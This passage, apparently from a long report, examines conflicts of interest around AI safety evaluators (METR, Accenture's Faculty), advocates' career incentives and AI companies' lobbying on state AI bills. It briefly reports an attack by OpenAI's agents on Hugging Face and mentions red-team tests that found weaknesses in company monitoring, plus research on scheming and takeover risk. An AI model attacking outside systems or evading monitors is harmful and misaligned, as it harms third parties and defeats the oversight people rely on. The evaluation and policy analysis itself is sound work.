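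Some White House officials and AI executives have similar doubts and see existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). One of the lead outside investigators of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That addresses the most serious concern, but it would be more useful to know when OpenAI first approached him. Curi also notes that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR.

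AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to testing models. This is a good reason to hire them, but METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so it should usually be able to avoid assigning them to companies where their partner or housemate works.

METR promises to disclose any remaining conflicts in each assessment, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, also publishes conflict-of-interest rules. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it wants evaluators to learn from larger, well-established industries. Disclosure lets readers discount a favorable assessment, but they can't tell by how much, and disclosing a friendship doesn't make it easier for an evaluator to write a harsh report.

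#### Too few people

METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees. Gyges believes that only a handful of them work directly on evaluating models. Given the list of 25 technical staff, that is an exaggeration, even if many of them do other research. But Gyges is right that METR has few people for this work. Placing six people at each of the five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments would take 30 of its roughly 35 employees.

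Hiring is now a harder problem than funding, because it is difficult to find people who know enough about frontier models and don't already work for the companies that build them. If each employee costs $500,000 a year including overheads, $71 million would pay for a staff of 35 for about four years, or 70 for about two.

#### Free use of the models

METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which the companies sell access to their models. Gyges points out that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's are probably worth millions of dollars. METR agrees that the free tokens are "significant" and says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

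Those uses raise different concerns. METR has to run Claude to test it, and a company does an inspector no favour by giving free access to what is being inspected. But when METR uses free tokens to write software or pursue its own research, Anthropic is covering one of METR's own expenses. METR could end that subsidy by paying for the tokens it uses for this other work. If they cost $5 million a year, that would be about 7% of the commitments METR raised in six months.

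#### Indirect funding

Gyges connects Anthropic to METR through Coefficient Giving, whose former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR appears to have mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

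Links between METR's supporters and Anthropic are easier to establish. METR's own list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and grants recommended by Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men invested in Anthropic's first funding round. METR bans donations from employees of frontier companies but not from investors, who may own far more of a company than most of its staff do.

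Bass goes much further. He says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which is wrong, since METR has taken no money from AI companies. His claim that safety groups can't afford to let Anthropic fail is also a large exaggeration in METR's case. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, none of which needs Anthropic's shares to survive. If Anthropic collapsed, METR might have less to spend, but it would be unlikely to close.

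Bass also argues that METR profits from fear, because alarming results bring in donations and new powers. That would lead METR to exaggerate the danger. Gyges instead expects METR to go easy on Anthropic, which would mean playing the danger down.

#### Access that Anthropic can withdraw

Gyges ranks this objection last, but it may be the strongest. METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission, which everyone at METR knows it can withdraw. Of the 15 model evaluations on METR's list, 12 came from partnerships with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test. METR would lose most of this work if American companies stopped cooperating.

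Amodei's comparison with banking is therefore generous. Gyges writes that bank regulators "will send bank employees to prison", which isn't quite right either, since supervisors have to refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. But a supervisor can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank can't dismiss the supervisor, whereas METR can only publish. Publishing gives METR some power, because people would notice if Anthropic expelled it after a damning report. Anthropic could more safely let an agreement run out a year later and hire somebody friendlier.

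METR has not claimed a regulator's powers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes METR as saying that it had never meant to claim "to have audited anything" and that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots. Gyges accuses METR of failing to correct Amodei's comparison.

Nine days after that accusation, a METR employee published a correction of sorts. Writing in her own name, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. Someone hoping to sell audits would be unlikely to announce that the science wasn't ready for them. A cynic can answer, as Yew and Judge do about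 companies' own tests, that immature science is also a reason to fund more research, which METR does.

### The October and November reviews

METR's assessments of Anthropic are a better test of its independence than its list of friends and donors. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report concluding that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

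Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

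METR's review doesn't look like the work of an evaluator in Anthropic's pay. Anthropic could have vetoed it but let the criticism through with only minor changes to wording and methodology. The review also fits Bass's theory badly, because METR called the risk low when an organisation that profits from fear would have been tempted to call it high.

METR's verdict could suit both parties, because the finding that the risk is low lets Anthropic carry on, while the finding that the evidence is inadequate suggests that evaluators have more to do. That doesn't show the verdict is biased, since an honest evaluator would write the same thing if it were true. Readers can check some of the reasoning, but not the examples Anthropic withheld. The best way to find out whether METR was too lenient would be a second evaluation by someone with the same access and different social ties.

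In the next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early warning threshold for automating AI research, and thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed it. A company under commercial pressure has good reason to want its models to stay below that threshold.

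METR has also looked for faults at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, much as it has at Anthropic. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found a number of weaknesses. If METR were protecting Anthropic for its donors' sake, one would expect it to treat the two companies less evenly.

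With the new access, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The report opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing.

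Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how it trains its models would be valuable to OpenAI. But the public has to trust METR's judgment, and a conflict of interest does the most damage when people must rely on that trust. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### The Accenture partnership

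Two days after Gyges complained that Anthropic had not signed an agreement with a real auditor, the company announced one with Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models, assessing their alignment and trying to defeat their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its record six months.

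Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets the financial condition. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, and even if Anthropic's whole $200 million a year went to Accenture in fees, that would be about 0.3% of the total. But Faculty is a much smaller business, and the people who run it may depend heavily on this one client.

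The operational part is harder to pass. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group around Claude, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's consultants would have to explain to their clients why they had recommended it. METR has no such product to protect, so Accenture's conflict is more serious on this point.

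Anthropic admits in its announcement that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, or what embedded evaluators should see and report. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic pays for the work directly but says the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and neither source of funding exists yet. Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, but it could have given the same money to independent trustees and let them choose the evaluator, without waiting for other companies to join a fund.

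The partnership is the best evidence so far about who profits from evaluation. The big money has gone to a mainstream consulting firm, although critics describe the field as a jobs programme for effective altruists. Yandle's bootleggers, who support rules because they profit from them, may turn out to be consultants. Other established firms want some of the money too. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing evaluations leave out important things, such as how often a model creates weaknesses in software. He may be right, but Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients and would gain if customers agreed with him.

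### Remedies and what they would cost

Accountants, banks and carmakers have dealt with similar conflicts, and most of the remedies for AI evaluators come from those industries. To compare their costs, suppose that six frontier companies each host ten evaluators, at $500,000 a year per evaluator. The system then costs $30 million a year before any reform.

| Remedy | Added cost, on these assumptions | Who bears it |
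|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | About $1.5 million a year, if administration costs 5% | The AI companies |
| Government payment | None in total, but $30 million moves to the public budget | Taxpayers, or the companies through a levy |
| Assignment by an outside body | Little money, but poorer matches between evaluators and companies | Evaluators and companies |
| Rotation every two years | $3.75 million a year, if each new team needs three months to learn the company's systems | Whoever funds the evaluators |
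| Ban on equity | Little for the system, possibly millions of dollars for one recruit | People who leave AI companies to become evaluators |

Pooled funding stops a company from cutting off an evaluator that criticised it, but the companies could still keep the whole pool small, so somebody else should set the contributions. Government payment solves that problem but makes the work depend on politics. Trump has called the danger a hoax, and an administration that believed this could leave the posts empty. A levy can give a regulator some protection. The main American supervisor of national banks, for example, is funded largely by fees from the banks and doesn't need annual funding from Congress.

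Who chooses an evaluator matters at least as much as who pays. An evaluator paid from a neutral fund will still want to please Anthropic if Anthropic decides which evaluators to hire next year. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

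The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. It also relied on having a second inspector measure the smoke from the same chimney. AI lacks a comparable check if Cotra is right that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model would try to escape control. Random assignment would still help with simpler matters, such as checking whether a company ran the tests it promised or reported an incident on time.

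Rotation is the most expensive remedy in the table and might be the least practical. It keeps evaluators from growing attached to a company, which is why American law makes the partner leading a public company's audit step aside after five years. But it works only if there are enough qualified replacements. If only three organisations can do the work, they will soon return to companies they have already evaluated. Rotation also gives more outsiders access to a company's secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

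A ban on equity costs little and is easy to check, but it has to cover an evaluator's staff as well as the organisation. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, so someone who moved to METR today might have to stay out of assessments of Anthropic until then. If they then sold $2 million of shares and the price later doubled, the move would have cost them $2 million. METR needs people with that experience, so a strict ban would worsen its staff shortage. It would lose fewer recruits if they could work on other companies' models while they sell their shares.

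None of these measures gives a company a reason to accept evaluation. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post that recommends that independent bodies run AI companies' tests, points to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because a good rating helps sell cars. A bank choosing between Claude and a rival model might value a safety rating in the same way. The comparison works less well for the dangers that worry METR most, because a model that escaped control would also harm people who had never bought it.

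## How careers inside the field shape what advocates ask for

Evaluators can disclose friendships and shareholdings, but few disclosure rules cover which advice would help someone get their next job. Some of the best descriptions of this career pressure come from people who work in the field. They notice things outsiders miss, though several also want donors to fund more of the work they do. Some of the rewards they describe favour alarm and new rules, while others favour caution and deference to AI companies.

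### Research over lobbying

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that urged Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In 2025 its usual donors stopped funding it. He appealed to the public for money, warning that CAIP would otherwise have to close after 30 days, and it later closed. His appeal was the first of seven posts in the series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), which argues that safety donors fund too much research and too little political work.

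Green-Lowe went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of American organisations and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He relied on snap judgments about who belonged and kept the list private. He left out technical researchers, government staff, CAIP's own ten people and the 22 at Epoch AI. Counting CAIP's staff as advocates and Epoch's as researchers would lower the ratio to 3.4.

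He compares researchers to surveyors. One surveyor can help a crew of 1,000 builders, but if only two people are building a house, neither should be a full-time surveyor. Similarly, a policy paper changes little unless someone turns it into a bill and someone else persuades legislators to support it. He complains that a 73-page RAND report on whether AI could cause extinction mostly called for more research and gave officials nothing specific to do. He also kept meeting congressional staff who lacked basic facts. In April 2025 the director of one district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

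A researcher who needs another grant has an incentive to end a paper by recommending further research. Yew and Judge made a similar complaint about AI companies.

Green-Lowe blames the imbalance on the people who award the grants. He looked up the staff of five safety funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political experts. Only one person clearly qualified as a political expert. Green-Lowe reached five by adding fractions for people with some experience and for jobs that one funder was still trying to fill. He found nobody among them who had awarded grants outside effective altruism. He had previously helped distribute public money for homelessness services by scoring applications against published criteria, and he found nothing similar at the AI funders. Donors eventually told him that other groups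 were more cost-effective than CAIP, but they couldn't or wouldn't say how they measured it.

That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that grantmakers chose research because they used to be researchers. Green-Lowe reached that conclusion by ruling out other explanations, but he didn't rule out enough of them. Besides the limits on foundations, people who give to lobbying groups usually get no tax deduction, so tax law alone would push money towards research. CAIP also made mistakes. It hired too quickly, and two founding members left early.

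Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, took up the argument a year later. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he says that companies and governments already know of many measures that would make AI safer but aren't using them. He repeats Green-Lowe's ratio and would prefer one advocate, or even three, for every researcher. On Green-Lowe's figures, about 73 researchers would have to become advocates to reach the lower target and 138 to reach the higher one. Segerie thinks few will want to, because status in the field comes from research. He points out that academics have the h-index, a score based on how often others cite their papers, but that no equivalent score exists for changing minds.

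Whether Segerie is right depends mostly on how much the known measures would achieve. He cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies carry on roughly as they are and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to 19%. These figures are one person's guesses. A commenter doubted that today's best practices would be enough. If they aren't, research matters more than Segerie thinks. Segerie replied that the way to find out is to apply them.

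Both men would gain if donors took their advice, and Segerie tells readers to discount his argument for that reason. Even so, the headcount is hard to reconcile with critics' view that the field exists to win income from new rules. Krueger's traders travelled to the capital to get their licences, whereas most of the people Green-Lowe counted were writing papers. But his count is from 2025, and campaigning has grown since.

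### Access

An advocate who wants a second meeting with a minister has a reason not to sound alarming in the first, and so will probably give advice that officials already find acceptable. A comment on the LessWrong post *Our current big stupid* says that much of the AI governance community works within the current "Overton window", the range of policies that mainstream politicians take seriously.

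Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI. The submission named no specific danger, not even cyberattacks. The groups hoped it would get them access to officials, and they worried that officials who disagreed about a risk would stop reading. Segerie's organization, CeSIA, hesitated for two weeks, asked the others to name the risks, and finally sent its own submission. But CeSIA had itself removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which Segerie now regrets.

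Segerie's broader evidence of self-censorship is weaker. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter then used an AI model to read them all and found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that only about nine discussed extinction or a comparable catastrophe. McAleese's list of safety organisations was short, so most of the submissions must have come from other groups, which may not expect a catastrophe.

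Green-Lowe reports a more deliberate kind of moderation. He kept his list private partly because some groups that seem to focus on catastrophic risk try hard to look like ordinary think tanks. He thinks this disguise is a mistake, because a politician who believes it has no reason to call them about AI, and one who sees through it won't trust them. The disguise also makes suspicions of a hidden network more credible, and Weiss-Blatt would have much less to uncover if these groups openly said they feared extinction.

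Advocates who speak frankly about extinction can still get access to lawmakers. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, recalls that people advised the campaign group ControlAI to talk about "current issues" instead of extinction. ControlAI ignored the advice, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and won the support of 112 for a campaign about superintelligence, extinction and binding regulation. Segerie adds that one ControlAI employee in Canada formed a cross-party group of MPs and prompted parliamentary hearings.

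Alfour is describing his own side's success, and lawmakers who accept a briefing may already be sympathetic. Supporting a campaign is also easier for them than voting for a law that AI companies oppose. Still, 112 out of about 150 is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislators shun anyone who mentions extinction. International bodies may be less receptive. Segerie says these bodies invite CeSIA partly because they see it as a serious organisation, and that groups that only campaign hit a "glass ceiling" there.

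A campaign that needs viewers and supporters has an incentive to sound alarmed, unlike a think tank that advises the European Commission, which benefits from being moderate. ControlAI, for example, starts by getting people's attention, through advertisements for the public and cold emails to politicians, and a frightening message usually does that better than a measured one.

### Jobs at AI companies

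Policy staff at nonprofits can often earn much more at an AI company. Some move, as Karnofsky did when he went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, but it is unclear how many do. Segerie, who founded the training programme ML4Good, says that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, and mentions the European AI Office, the British AI Security Institute and MATS as employers. Horizon's figure for alumni in policy or government work might include people on OpenAI's policy team. Neither figure shows what share of alumni join AI companies.

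Some people have worked in companies, nonprofits and government. Christiano went from OpenAI to a nonprofit, and by late 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer. He is now on the board of OpenAI's foundation, but these moves don't seem to have softened his view of the danger from AI.

People who take a company job may find it harder to speak freely. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said these checks influenced which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company won't release. A former OpenAI researcher said claims about AI's benefits faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

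Those accounts concern people who are already employed. The evidence that hoping for a job at an AI company makes people less critical is mostly anecdotal, like Kokotajlo's remark that many advocates risk being "too cozy" with the companies. Ambition could also make someone more critical. An evaluator who wants to work at Anthropic might try to earn a job offer by finding flaws in the company's safeguards.

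People who fear AI can work at Anthropic, where Hubinger kept his job after publicly agreeing with Coxon. Job applicants would find it more awkward to support a law that stopped the company from training its next model. If company jobs do soften advocates' positions, the effect should therefore show up more in the remedies they propose than in how they describe the danger. A good test would compare what the same people recommended before and after they changed employers.

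Leaving a company can also advance the cause. By July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, Segerie had suggested that employees of AI companies could sign statements, dissent on the record or "even quit with a viral tweet". This shows that an advocate had seen the value of the tactic in advance, and anyone who thinks Coxon's resignation was planned could cite it. But it was one idea in a long public list, and nothing in the list connects Segerie with Coxon.

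### A small community

Many of these people know each other. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers share donors and offices and sometimes live with or date one another. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written about why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in the usual academic venues. One reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Even professionals must earn members' trust before they can join the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion.

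In such a community, the safest career move is to work on what its leaders and donors already favour. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called technical researchers' surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, sees something similar in Washington, where a few advocacy groups mostly share "a narrow strand of tactical thinking". He thinks they have every incentive to protect their position as employees of AI companies look for places to donate.

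Agreement among researchers can also bias them towards alarm. Transformer quotes a paper that compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the flawed ape-language studies of fifty years ago. The paper took the danger seriously but warned that a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected rogue AI might read too much into their results. The attack on Hugging Face has since strengthened the case for studying such behaviour, but people can still misread an individual experiment when they expect its result.

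The community tolerates criticism of its strategy. Green-Lowe and Segerie published theirs on forums its members read, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the central donors in the network Transformer described. Segerie complains that advocates agree too little about policy. He writes that industry lobbyists all want less regulation, while safety advocates bring scattered demands to international summits.

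His solution is for donors to stop rejecting groups for duplicating others' work, since officials rarely change their minds until they have heard a message from several independent people. That is probably good advice about persuasion, but it would worry Weiss-Blatt, because one donor could be paying all of those people. The groups could largely answer this objection by naming their main donors at the start of a meeting.

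### Opposite incentives in one job

Suppose an analyst at a safety nonprofit has to advise a senator on a bill that would place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. The advice that would most help the analyst's career depends on what job the analyst hopes to get next.

| What the analyst wants | Advice that would help |
|---|---|
| Another research grant | Study evaluation methods for two years before passing a law |
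| More meetings with a cautious senator | Keep the evaluators and drop the power to block models |
| A job at Anthropic | Praise the evaluators, which Anthropic supports, and say little about blocking |
| A job as a government evaluator | Pass the whole bill |
| The respect of friends who expect extinction | Pass the whole bill, then ask for a stronger one |

An honest analyst could give any of these answers, so readers can infer little about motive from the advice alone. A critic also cannot predict what the field will ask for just by assuming that its members are ambitious.

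Green-Lowe and Segerie mostly found timidity, in the form of too much study and politeness. But both want bolder campaigns, so they were more likely to notice timidity than exaggeration. An insider who thought the field was too alarmist would collect different examples, such as studies that overinterpret a model's odd behaviour.

### Power without bad motives

Richard Ngo, who was working at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that outsiders have good reason to distrust safety advocates whatever their motives. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and favouring people who worry about AI when awarding jobs and grants.

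All campaigns seek power to some degree. Ngo thinks AI safety does so more than most because its members focus on results, believe time is short and try to win over elites. Outsiders can't see their motives, and people who want power often find noble reasons for it, so it makes sense to judge a proposal by who would gain power and to resist it if those people are its proposers. Ngo sees such resistance in the criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of a movement for open-source AI. In the comments, he added that most proposals for safety regulation would also give their proposers power, because they would let AI safety people decide which models are allowed.

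This comes close to the rent-seeking charge without accusing anyone of greed. Someone who founded an evaluator purely out of fear would still deserve scrutiny if a law gave evaluators a veto over new models. But scrutiny can lead to a better law instead of none. Fire codes, for example, give inspectors power, and they usually let building owners appeal inspectors' decisions.

Several readers objected that Ngo's employer was seeking far more power than any nonprofit and would probably benefit if safety advocates had less influence. Ngo added a disclosure about his job and a note that AI companies seek power too. Another reader asked how he knew that groups like the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, were less power-seeking. He had no measurements and admitted he wasn't certain. Someone else pointed out that environmentalists would have met resistance however they behaved,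 because polluters don't like paying for the damage they cause; AI companies have a similar reason to resist safety rules.

Habryka, whose organisation Good Ventures had stopped funding, denied that the people Ngo described formed a single power base. Ngo replied that they were like Episcopalians and Baptists, whose differences matter a great deal to them but look small to a Muslim or an atheist. Another objection was that asking the government to restrict AI gives the person asking almost no extra power. This objection holds for a volunteer who writes to a senator, but much less for someone who expects to run the new agency.

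The events of September 2026 fit Ngo's theory better than his advice. He had recommended informing the public because people are less likely to see that as a bid for power. Coxon did so about as directly as anyone could, but critics pointed to the network around him, the kind of structure Ngo said would provoke distrust. Coxon's experience suggests that even a plain public warning is still judged by a reputation that other people have already built.

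A later review of Ngo's post argued that he and many of his readers had underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety out of partisan politics. The reviewer blamed America's electoral system and expected the issue to become more polarised as it gained prominence, so advocates would have to trade off public attention against bipartisan support. The response to Coxon partly supports this view. It mostly followed party lines, but one bill won support from senators at opposite ends of the AI debate.

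## Whether large AI companies have sought and obtained the rules

Most large AI companies have opposed safety advocates' bills, which would be surprising if the advocates served those companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047, the California bill that safety advocates campaigned for in 2024, and all have favoured a federal law that would override state rules. Anthropic is the main exception, though its support for state bills has often been late or conditional.

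### State bills and the attempt to override them

The table shows what each company said or did about three state bills and federal pre-emption (overriding state laws). It covers 2024 and 2025, when the main fights over these bills took place.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, signed 2025) | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it | Supported the final version | For |
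| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Against a ten-year ban on state rules |
| Google | Opposed | No public endorsement | No public endorsement | For |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Opposed through a trade group | For |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed | For |

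SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI told its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should set such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, had no audit or shutdown requirement. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it anyway. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed both, so it would have benefited.

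New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fell from 0.1% of revenue to 0.01%. OpenAI supported the amended act.

The companies tried hardest to stop states from regulating AI. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban state AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law. A year later,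 California's SB 53 was in force and New York had opened registration under the RAISE Act, so the companies had still not stopped the states.

This record fits badly with Andreessen's prediction that big companies would use regulation to build a cartel. It also weakens Yandle's main example, Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency. Two years later, Altman told the Senate that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Soon afterward, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded the same campaign against state regulation.

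The AI Now Institute's account, that companies prefer voluntary standards and resist binding rules, fits the record much better. It can also explain why companies accept a weak law after defeating a strong one.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's record supports the charge more strongly, because it has backed rules that its competitors fought. In July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators amended the bill. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier AI and to limit the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted much of this. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain.

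Anthropic asked California not to create a regulator, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had planned to capture one. Its amendments reduced its competitors' legal risk as well as its own.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, five days before the legislature passed it. Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. The law therefore required Anthropic to change little, while a competitor that had no safety framework would have to write one. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, so SB 53 gave Anthropic little advantage over its strongest competitors.

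In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the number of state AI bills. Amodei replied that SB 53 spared small companies and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. His reply answers the charge well for startups that build products on Claude, since Anthropic earns more when they do well, but less well for startups that want to build a rival model.

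Anthropic's first response to the RAISE Act also fits poorly with Sacks's theory. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the bill too broad and warned that large fines for minor breaches could hurt smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, said the bill would not apply to them. Clark may have misread the bill, but someone trying to burden small companies would have had no reason to object.

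Anthropic also opposed the ten-year ban on state regulation, which Amodei called "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. He wanted Congress to set a transparency standard and was open to that standard replacing state laws. Anthropic therefore disagreed with OpenAI and Google mainly about whether Congress should block state laws before it had written any federal rules.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

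In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News found. They included three safety groups: the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project and Encode, a small organisation that co-sponsored SB 53.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August to serve him with OpenAI's request for his private communications about SB 53, which was then before the legislature. Johnston said OpenAI asked the Midas Project for the names of journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees it had talked to about the company's restructuring.

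Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode's brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit raised questions about who was funding the group. The question was legitimate, because Encode had taken part in the case, and Musk owns a competing AI company and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them, and OpenAI did not need Calvin's messages about a state bill to find out who paid Calvin. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

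OpenAI evidently suspected that a rival was using nonprofits against it, which is a version of the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory with Musk as the bootlegger. But OpenAI would have had little reason to demand these groups' correspondence if it had thought they were working in its favour.

### Lobbying

Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on privacy and children's safety, so only part of it was spent on AI rules.

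Safety groups have far fewer people to do this. Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of about 56 full-time American advocates on AI governance in 2025. If each cost $250,000 a year to employ, the total would be about $14 million, a little over half of what Meta spent on lobbying. This comparison understates the gap, because disclosed lobbying leaves out much of what companies spend on public relations and policy research, while Green-Lowe's count included people who do more than lobby.

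An earlier count supports the same conclusion. The campaign group Public Citizen found that industry had hired 85% of the people who lobbied Washington on AI in 2023, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They also cite a Politico report that companies such as Google and Microsoft were funding congressional staffers who worked on AI. Both Horizon's donors and the companies were therefore paying for expertise inside Congress, and the companies had a more direct financial stake in the staffers' advice.

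### Campaign money

The safety side is much better funded in elections. Most of the money on both sides goes through super PACs, campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

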